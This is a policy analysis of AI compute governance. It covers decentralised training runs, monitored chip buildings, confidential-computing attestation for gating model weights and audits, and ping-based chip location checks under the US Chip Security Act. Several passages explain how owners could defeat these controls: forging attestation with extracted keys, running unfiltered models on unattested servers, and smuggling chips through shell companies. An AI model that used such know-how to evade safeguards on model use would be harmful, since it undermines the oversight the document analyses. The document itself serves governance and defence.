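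Someone who starts from a downloaded model needs even less computing power. Scher and colleagues account for this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. But a cluster of 100 H100s, which has no distinctive external signs, could reach that limit in 29 days.

### Training one model on distant machines

Dividing a training run among several small sites used to be impractical because the machines must keep their copies of the model identical. Ordinarily, each machine works on different text, and after every step they all exchange their proposed changes to the weights. At 60 megabits a second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed, training a model of 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years.

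Low-communication training reduces both how often the machines exchange changes and how much they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which up to 20 participants at a time trained a model of 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Each round had five steps:

1. Every participant started with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trained its copy for 30 steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. This took about 20 minutes.
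3. Each compared its new weights with the old ones. From every block of 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest, rounded them to 2 bits each, and saved most of what it had left out to add to the next round.
4. Participants uploaded these compressed changes and downloaded everybody else's.
5. Each participant averaged the same set of changes and applied the average, so all copies were identical again.

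Participants kept 64 of the 4,096 changes in each block and sent each one as 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, or 896 bits per block. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would have taken 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants also exchanged changes only once every 30 steps, which reduced total traffic by a factor of about 4,400. An exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of their time training.

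The method reduces the quality of the trained model. Epoch AI reports that, for an earlier version, going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. Covenant-72B nevertheless scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this result shows that the method works at that size but gives little evidence about whether it can compete with current models.

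### One company with many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) separates two uses of these methods that policy debates often confuse. It uses "distributed training" for a run that one organisation coordinates over several data centres, and "decentralised training" for a run on machines that a community contributes, with no central organisation coordinating them.

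Large companies already train over several data centres, mainly because of electricity. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, November 2026) reported that these limits were pushing the largest clusters past single data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Each site would draw more than 800 MW, so satellites could easily find it, and a government could still give orders to the company.

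Thresholds are harder to enforce against someone who wants to stay below them. Kryś and colleagues warn that a customer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a reportable total. The companies would have to share information about their customers to notice this, and the paper finds that work on such checks is progressing too slowly. Programs that recognise AI training automatically do not yet solve the problem. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, they have identified training from power use, network traffic and similar signs with 95% accuracy, but this was in cooperative data centres, and their accuracy falls when a run spans several providers.

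Definitions can also become outdated. The revoked US Executive Order 14110 required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations a second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The network condition made sense when fast connections were essential for training a large model, but Covenant's participants trained one over ordinary internet connections.

### Many owners and no company

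Volunteer runs leave governments fewer means of enforcement. Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about the loss of an off switch. If participants coordinate directly, a run can continue when some of them leave, and a government has no single organisation it can order to stop the run. Capable models could also reach more people, even if the companies that now publish weights stopped doing so. They add, however, that no training system was fully decentralised by 2025.

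The two 2026 runs still had centralized parts. Anyone with the necessary hardware could join Covenant's run, but a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones counted. Participants exchanged files through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Each participant also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so controls on AI chips could have reached them.

Controls of that kind would mostly have missed the training run that *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. The company Pluralis Research divided the model's layers into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, compressed its results by a factor of about 100 and sent them to a machine holding the next stage. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times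 without stopping the run, which was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre.

Because each contributor held only one stage, none of them had the full model. Avraham and colleagues want to develop this into a system from which nobody can extract the weights, so that the network as a whole, rather than a single custodian, keeps the model and its value. Pluralis-8B was not yet such a system, because a single program run by Pluralis decided which machines could join, and the company's services saved copies of the training state. A government could have ordered Pluralis to stop admitting machines.

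Volunteer runs are also small. Estimated the same way as for Marin, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10^22. A single site with 1,000 H100s could train Covenant-72B in two weeks and Pluralis-8B in 18 hours. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues called Covenant's run the largest of its kind. It falls within the range that Epoch AI had given three months earlier for the biggest internet runs, and used about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model of 2025. For now, anyone with enough money to break a rule would do better to train at a small hidden site than to rely on hundreds of strangers' computers.

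Training runs over the internet could become much larger. Epoch AI found that these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier training, and that at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. It doubts that volunteers can assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. But a run could break the rules without matching the frontier. If the largest internet run grew 20-fold from Covenant's size in a year, it would reach almost 10^25 FLOP by March 2027. Covenant's run doesn't show that this growth is continuing, because it did not exceed the range Epoch AI had already reported. Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, once had enough computing power, at least on paper, to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

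### Does scattered training spread power?

Supporters of decentralised training hope that communities will own models together and depend less on a few large companies. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that people and institutions could help train a model on private records without handing them to a developer, and that countries could cooperate without sending data across borders. The researchers take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall.

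The data argument seems the stronger of the two, because large companies can't easily copy the advantage if data owners trust only a system that lets them keep their data. These companies can copy better training methods and apply them to far more chips, so Kryś and colleagues expect the largest to stay ahead. Decentralised training would then give the public better models of its own, though not the leading ones. Users could still fall back on these models if a government or supplier withdrew a service, and they would have helped in the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

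A fully decentralised run would do very well on the test of who holds power, because its participants would share control of the rules and the off switch, and no outsider could order them all to stop. For the same reasons, it would do badly on the test of stopping a determined violator.

### Putting every chip in a monitored building

People who accept more concentration would address both small and scattered sites by allowing no significant group of AI chips outside monitored buildings. Scher and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as part of an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and only this one would consolidate chips in this way. Inspectors would have continuous access to the buildings, aided by cameras and measurements of the chips' work. If they couldn't verify what some of the hardware was doing,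 its operators would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

Monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers. At 40% of peak, that many would need about five years to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold leaves a wide margin. Monitoring would also cover volunteer runs on data-centre hardware. Eight B200s have roughly the capacity of 18 H100s, so even the smallest participant in Covenant's run would have had to move its server into a monitored building.

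Consolidation is probably the strongest mechanism available inside those buildings, because an operator can cut the power to every chip at once, whatever software the chips are running. But it does nothing about chips that owners fail to declare, and a group of 16 chips is far too small for satellites or electricity records to pick out. Inspectors would depend on sales records and informants to find them.

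The plan would concentrate considerable power. It doesn't require one world computing company, since owners could keep title to their chips and each country could have its own buildings. But universities and small firms would need permission to use equipment that they now keep on site, and inspectors would learn a great deal about everybody's work. A government that wanted to seize its country's chips, or deny them to an opponent, would find them already gathered in a few places. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would run the system, who would supervise it and what would trigger a response to a violation, which are most of the questions that decide whether such a system would be tolerable.

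### Where AI ends and other computing begins

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) rejects "AI" as a useful name for something to govern. He says the term covers a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, another version of his argument, describes AI as a general function of that system. He argues that large-scale machine learning has been part of the internet since its rise and raised the same public concerns then. If no clear line separates AI from other computing, a regulator who tries to control AI will end up trying to control everything. Mueller predicts that many proposals will be infeasible or require "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could be turned against the people who proposed them.

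The objection is too strong when applied to chip rules with high thresholds. People can disagree with such rules, but their boundary is clear. Nobody reaches 10^27 FLOP by accident, and a licence for runs of that size would affect only a handful of companies.

Mueller's argument is stronger at lower thresholds. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require monitoring of training runs from 10^22 FLOP, in addition to its prohibition. Training Pluralis-8B took more than twice that much computation, mostly on consumer gaming cards. To enforce the lower threshold against a similar run, inspectors would have to monitor home computers or the internet connections between them. Controlling AI training at that level would come very close to controlling distributed computing in general.

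## Attestation by AI chips in confidential computing

Inspectors in a monitored building can see that a chip is drawing power, but not what it is computing. Attestation, a chip's signed statement about its software, can provide some of that information. It comes from confidential computing, in which a program runs in a protected part of the hardware, often called an enclave, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who want to rent a machine without trusting the staff who run it.

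### How a verifier checks a chip

Nvidia has published only an outline of how its chips do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the details for the H100 from patents, Nvidia's published code and experiments of their own. With the random challenge that protocols of this kind use, a check goes as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the chip can use the secret key.
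2. When the chip starts, it computes fingerprints of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It combines its secret with these fingerprints to derive a second key, the attestation key.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip puts the number into a report with the fingerprints and signs the report with the attestation key. Nobody could have predicted the number, so the owner can't substitute an old report from before a change of software.
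5. The verifier checks the signature. It then follows a chain of five certificates, each confirming the next key, up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values, which are the fingerprints of approved firmware and drivers, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

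Server processors from Intel and AMD follow the same pattern, with certificates that lead back to the manufacturer. Their reports instead describe the software that the operator loaded into a confidential virtual machine, an enclave large enough to hold a whole operating system and its programs.

### Why the processor's report matters

An ordinary processor in the same server as the AI chip receives users' requests, loads the model and sends the chip its commands. A safety filter would normally run on that processor too. The AI chip's attestation report covers the chip's own firmware and driver, so it would look the same with or without the filter. Only the processor's report can show that the filter is present.

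The verifier needs reports from both the processor and the AI chip. The processor's report is more important because the confidential virtual machine fully controls how the AI chip is configured and holds the code and data before the chip gets them. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the AI chip's protection. Researchers have found many flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of confidential virtual machines, which the companies have to fix through updates.

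### Unlocking weights on an approved machine

Suppose a developer wants to let a university run a model on the university's own server, but only behind a safety filter. The developer publishes the software that the university must use, including the operating system, the filter and the program that runs the model. Anyone can compute this software's fingerprint, F. The university also downloads the model's weights, which are encrypted and useless without a key, K.

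The university starts the approved software in a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine creates a new key pair and keeps the secret key in its protected memory. It has the processor include the public key in its signed report, next to the developer's random number. The developer checks the certificates, the number and the AI chip's own report, and confirms that the software's fingerprint is F. If these checks pass, the developer encrypts K with the new public key and sends it. The virtual machine can then recover K and unlock the weights.

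If the university changes one character of the filter, the processor reports a fingerprint other than F and the developer doesn't send K. A second server can't decrypt a copy of the encrypted K, because the secret key that opens it exists only in the first server's protected memory. The approved software must also block any attempt to save K or export the weights, and somebody has to read the code to verify this.

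The secret key disappears when the server restarts, so the university has to ask for K again. The developer can refuse, for instance because the filter turned out to have a flaw. To be able to stop a server that is already running, the developer would have to design the approved software in advance to shut down unless it receives a new permission every day.

With attestation, a developer can let a model run on other people's machines and still decide who may unlock it. This is an option between offering the model as a service and releasing it openly. Attestation can't restore control over weights that are already public.

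### What a valid report proves

A valid report proves that a genuine machine started with this software and answered a challenge just now. It can't rule out that someone has since taken control of the software through a flaw that was there from the start, because the fingerprint would still be F.

Attestation also doesn't cover other machines. An owner of ten servers who has the model's weights can attest one server and run an unfiltered model on the other nine. Gaming cards can't be attested this way. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's method needs a data-centre chip and doesn't show where the machine is.

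An enclave can also help test whether the model's answers are harmless. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way for a developer and an auditor to run such a test without trusting each other. After both check the enclave's attestation, the developer sends it encrypted weights and the auditor sends it encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and a public log records the statement. This keeps the weights from the auditor and prevents the developer from training the model on the questions. A second enclave can later prove to users that the model they are using is the one that received the score.

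In a trial, Schnabl and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in an Amazon enclave on three standard tests of 500 questions each. On the test for toxic language, 2.4% of the model's answers were toxic. Attestation makes that figure trustworthy, but a regulator would still have to decide whether it is acceptable. The figure covers only the questions on the test.

### What confidential computing costs

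The audit trial was slow and expensive because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor without one, and $0.12 on an AI chip. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip run, but the enclave itself accounted for only a factor of 2.2, and the rest came from using an ordinary processor.

AI chips with their own confidential mode have removed most of this cost. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the mode on and off, on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and Intel processors. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in low figures, but they also published the bad results:

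| Work | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Running a small model on one chip with unmodified standard software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Confidential computing doesn't slow the chips' calculations, but encrypting what passes between them and the processor adds a delay. Each command takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In an artificial test with about 181 commands for each step of the model, sending them one at a time made a step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling them into one command reduced the slowdown to 4%. Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange data with each other, which must also be encrypted.

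At these rates, the 29-day training run from the earlier example would take 32 or 33 days, which a regulator could reasonably ask of a developer. But Asad and Grunseid measured only a single server. A run on 100,000 chips depends on connections between thousands of servers, and they expect those connections to be harder to protect with so little slowdown.

Confidential mode also switches off the chip's detailed performance records, since these could reveal protected data. Inspectors therefore can't use those records to tell training from ordinary use, and would have to rely on the attested software to report which is happening.

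### Who uses it so far

Companies have adopted the technology to keep data secret. In September 2026, the Canadian developer Cohere began offering a version of its Model Vault service in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read customers' requests (Kerner 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish all the software that runs the service so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Auditors need the published software because a fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does.

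When confidential computing prevents a company from reading requests, the company can't investigate misuse, which is one of a custodian's main tools. Any check for dangerous requests has to run inside the enclave. Attestation can at least prove to a regulator that the check is there, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that Anthropic's filters are in place.

On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on other companies' whole servers while keeping the weights secret. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies that support Nvidia's confidential computing, so the necessary hardware is becoming common in large data centres. This makes attested release of weights practical for ordinary business, because a cloud company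 that wants to host a leading model has a reason to accept the developer's conditions.

Confidential mode is optional. Someone who already has the weights, or who is training a new model, can leave it off, and the chip will run slightly faster. Attestation can therefore serve as a condition for getting something, such as a key or a licence. Using it to enforce a general prohibition would require a law that makes the mode mandatory and some way to find chips that run without it.

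### When the owner is the attacker

In October 2025, university researchers with physical access to the machines obtained attestation keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that isn't running. The keys came from processors, but SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the finding "also breaks GPU attestation", because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine.

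For a cloud customer, this is worrying but manageable. The likely attacker is a dishonest employee or an intruder, and the cloud company has a strong incentive to keep both away from its servers. Its guards, locked cages and cameras therefore protect the customer too.

When a government or a developer uses attestation to enforce a rule, it is trying to restrain the machine's owner, who controls the guards and cameras, can work in private for as long as it takes, and needs to succeed only once. Under the deterrence test, the equipment adds at most $1,000 to the cost of a violation, which is trivial compared with the price of an AI server. The expected penalty is also small, because the verifier has no obvious way to tell a forged report from a real one. The chip maker can revoke a stolen key, but only after learning of the theft. If the developer has already sent K to the machine, revocation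 is too late to stop the owner from keeping the weights for good.

The processor makers don't promise to stop such an owner. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), named after the research, repeated that its products are not designed to protect against such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and said AMD planned no fix. An April technical paper from Intel (2026) still offered only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory.

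These limits are reasonable for a product that Intel and AMD sell to cloud companies, but it would be a mistake to base a safety rule on protections the product does not offer. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before the October finding, relied on encrypted memory to keep out attackers with physical access. They ran their trial on Amazon's enclaves, which the finding did not cover, but described Intel's and AMD's as compatible alternatives.

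Chip makers can choose to fix flaws they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different flaw that also required physical access. AMD considered it out of scope as well, but released fixes in December 2025.

Nvidia has extended encryption to more of the machine. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypted neither its own memory nor its direct links to other AI chips, and that the next generation encrypted both. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 AI chips and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat. The added encryption lets a single protected system hold the largest models and makes data harder to read in transit. It doesn't show that an owner can no longer obtain the attestation keys, because the machines in the October finding already encrypted their memory.

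For now, attestation protects well against remote intruders and against organisations that won't risk tampering with hardware, such as a cloud company with many employees who might disclose it. It won't reliably stop a determined owner who is alone with the machine. Inspectors could keep owners away from the hardware in monitored buildings, or a manufacturer could seal the chip in an enclosure that reacts to interference. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the problem because they require no trust in a chip maker, but they take far more computation.

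### Who controls the certificates

Attestation gives the chip maker the most power. Nvidia certifies its chips' keys, runs the service that lists revoked certificates and supplies the reference values for firmware. If it revoked the certificates for a company's or country's chips, they would still compute, but they couldn't pass attestation or unlock weights that required it. The US government cut off Fable 5 with an order to one American company, and it could try giving a similar order to a chip maker.

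A chip maker could also forge attestation reports. Whoever controls the root key can certify a key that isn't inside any chip and use it to sign reports about machines that don't exist. A rival government would have to take the maker's word that this hasn't happened. Examining the chip wouldn't settle its doubts, because most of the relevant software is closed. Gu and colleagues found 1,042 places in the H100's control registers (small stores for settings and status) that the host could still read in confidential mode, and Nvidia hasn't published an explanation of what they all do.

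Intel has a similar role for its processors. When their trusted components need a security update, Intel decides what the new version is and everyone involved has to install it, as Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* explains. This arrangement is needed to repair flaws, but it makes a machine's trusted status depend on its manufacturer's continuing approval. Nvidia designs both the AI chips and the processors in Vera Rubin systems, so a verifier would no longer have a second company's certificates as a partial check.

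Whoever approves the reference value for the safety software, F in the example, decides what the filter blocks. A developer could use this power to forbid competitors' programs, and a government could demand a filter that blocks political subjects. Publishing the software lets users see such a change but not refuse it. Slow approval can also do harm, because every security repair changes the fingerprint. Until the new fingerprint is approved, a server must either keep running with a known flaw or install the repair and lose access to the weights.

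Attestation protects privacy better than central custody does. If the approved software keeps no logs, neither the developer nor the machine's owner sees what users ask. However, attestation requires no more institutions to agree than central custody does, since a single chip maker can revoke a certificate and a single developer can withhold K.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware to reduce dependence on any single maker and let each party choose which attestation to trust. This works for checking a score, because a false result from one maker's hardware would differ from the others. But it makes the weights less secure, because they must be loaded into each enclave used, and an attacker needs to break only one.

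## Location checks on exported chips: the US Chip Security Act

An attestation report shows that a genuine chip answered a challenge, but not where the chip was. By timing the answer, a verifier can also calculate the maximum distance to the chip. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which could make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The Act aims to enforce export controls rather than safety rules, but enforcing a safety rule about who may hold large amounts of computing also requires knowing where the chips went after the sale.

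### Chips that disappear after a legal sale

The US has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smuggling usually begins with a lawful sale to another country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then vanishes. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

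US prosecutors have brought several cases besides the $160 million one that Gomes cites. In March 2026 they charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarizes an NBC report. I-Connect007, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that American agencies have also hidden tracking devices in the packaging of server shipments and, in one 2024 case, inside the servers. People involved in the trade said they now inspect shipments for trackers.

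Nobody knows how many advanced chips have been smuggled into China. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 in 2024 and 2025, or about 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which set only a minimum, so researchers have to guess how much smuggling remains hidden. The total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling is hidden, and ten times as much if 90% is hidden.

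The smuggling of AI chips is no longer in dispute. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). In 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips.

### How a ping limits the distance

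The method that most supporters of the bill have in mind is ping-based location verification. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted machine at a known location, and works as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
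4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes t milliseconds to go from a server to the chip and back, it has travelled at most 200t km, so the chip is at most 100t km from the server. A 10 ms round trip therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km.

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server there gets a reply from it in 10 ms. The chip can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 1,900 km away and too far for a reply in 10 ms, or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. It could still be in Singapore, or in parts of Indonesia or Thailand, but an export rule may only need to exclude China. Ruling out China is harder from Hanoi, because the border is roughly 140 km away and a server there has to get its reply within 1.4 ms.

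Cables don't run straight, and routers and the chip itself take time to respond. Each millisecond this adds to the round trip raises the chip's maximum possible distance from the server by 100 km. Repeating the ping and keeping the fastest reply reduces this error, and servers in several cities can narrow the area further. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so this can only make a chip look farther from the server than it is. An honest owner with a poor connection may fail the check, but an owner can't make a chip in China appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by delaying its replies.

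The argument holds only while the secret key stays inside the chip, and someone with physical access might extract it. Tee and Happel therefore propose, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, to identify each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

### CSET compares the alternatives

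*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares pings with other ways of finding a chip. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in September 2026. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which can use satellites, the networks that a chip connects to, or pings. Transformer points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake.

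CSET assessed whether methods of checking a chip's location were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between pings and physical inspections, the researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than pings. CSET therefore recommends pings as the main method, with inspectors following up the leads. It expects this approach to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Simulations can't show how smugglers would respond, though, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

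The landmark servers look cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even the higher figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the March 2026 case. CSET calls the cost of the whole system "feasible but non-trivial". Following up alarms takes staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few to spare. If 1% of a million honestly held chips missed a check each month because of maintenance or bad connections, BIS would have 10,000 false alarms to sort out. Many would come from the same buildings, which would reduce the number of visits, but staff would still have to distinguish power cuts from thefts.

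Despite its recommendation, CSET writes that the significant shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. By the formula above, even that accuracy requires a reply in about a third of a millisecond. Two more serious problems listed in the same article are that pings don't show who is using a chip and that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

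### From the 2025 bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group that included Representative Bill Foster introduced a matching bill in the House. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill covered high-performance AI chips in two export-control classes and required each chip to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. The deadline was 180 days after enactment. The bill didn't require a way to disable chips remotely (a kill switch), which isn't needed to check a chip's location by ping.

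The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger's reading of the text, shows how much it left to the Commerce Department:

- **Mechanisms:** Software, firmware, hardware or physical security can all qualify. The roughly four options include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site and ping-based checks. One is enough, and Commerce decides which. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also mentions attestations by companies.
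- **Deadline:** Commerce must impose the requirement within one year of enactment, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments.
- **Standard:** The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate".

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice, because an owner who can predict a periodic inspection can prepare for it. That is right, and the Commerce Department could require this when it writes the rule. The Act also seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay with their owner, because it applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Regulation may not be able to close that gap.

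In July 2026, congressional negotiators were preparing to fold the Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, gave it on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that the final text was still to come and that the Chip Security Act part would let Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package in remarks his office released on 6 December. The Act is not in force. If it becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, Commerce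 will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, opposed the committee's version in March 2026 as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and another industry group had asked Congress to study feasibility before legislating. Some critics argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, far longer than the 180 days originally allowed.

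Supporters reply that no redesign is necessary. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the chips already contain the key that a location check needs. IAPS researchers think a firmware update could cost less than $1 million, and one of the institute's estimates is that the whole system could be ready in six months. The method has also worked in a demonstration on H100s that used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. This counters the claim that the chips can't do it, but doesn't prove that the system would work for millions of chips in dozens of countries.

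Rep. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) adds that, by his account, they never put anything in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Foster sponsors the bill, and his memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia's own software now supports his claim.

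The commercial objection is more persuasive. Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American authority, and some may turn to Chinese makers such as Huawei. Beijing summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 to discuss location tracking and other alleged security risks in its H20 chips, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). But three companies that develop location technology told Congress in a letter that they expect better verification to speed up export approvals and open new markets. They acknowledge that they would profit.

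Both effects are plausible for different buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his firm would adopt tracking if it helped customers in Malaysia get approval for chips. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening were facing a new layer of compliance. A government that fears American pressure would have less reason to accept tracking in exchange for approval, and a check run from Washington could make Huawei's weaker chips more attractive to it.

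### Nvidia's own tracking software

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026. The software lets customers monitor the health and location of their chips. It estimates location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it relies partly on the same principle as a ping.

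On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the US. These are companies that buy AI chips to rent them out. BIS will be able to use the results in audits. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date or list of chips, and didn't say what happens to a company that refuses.

The requirement would be a large change from the current voluntary scheme. That scheme covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's worldwide count (which includes other makers' chips) and less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in two years. Checks would also be weaker on older chips. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although the older H100 also has attestation keys.

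A neocloud that reports its chips' location every day probably isn't shipping them to China. Requiring location-reporting software still helps, because a buyer who plans to divert chips must either install it, in which case their disappearance will be noticed, or find another seller.

### What a location can enforce

A smuggled chip keeps working even if it fails its location checks or stops responding to them. BIS gets only a lead, starting with the last company known to have had the chip. Suppose a shell company orders 10,000 chips in five batches and sends each on to China. A monthly check could expose the first 2,000 in time to stop the other four batches. Without it, investigators might learn of the scheme years later. But the same people can order the next batch through a new company, which CNAS says takes hours or days to set up. Location checks are therefore more effective against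 rings that need a few large, repeated orders than against those that can spread their purchases over many small buyers.

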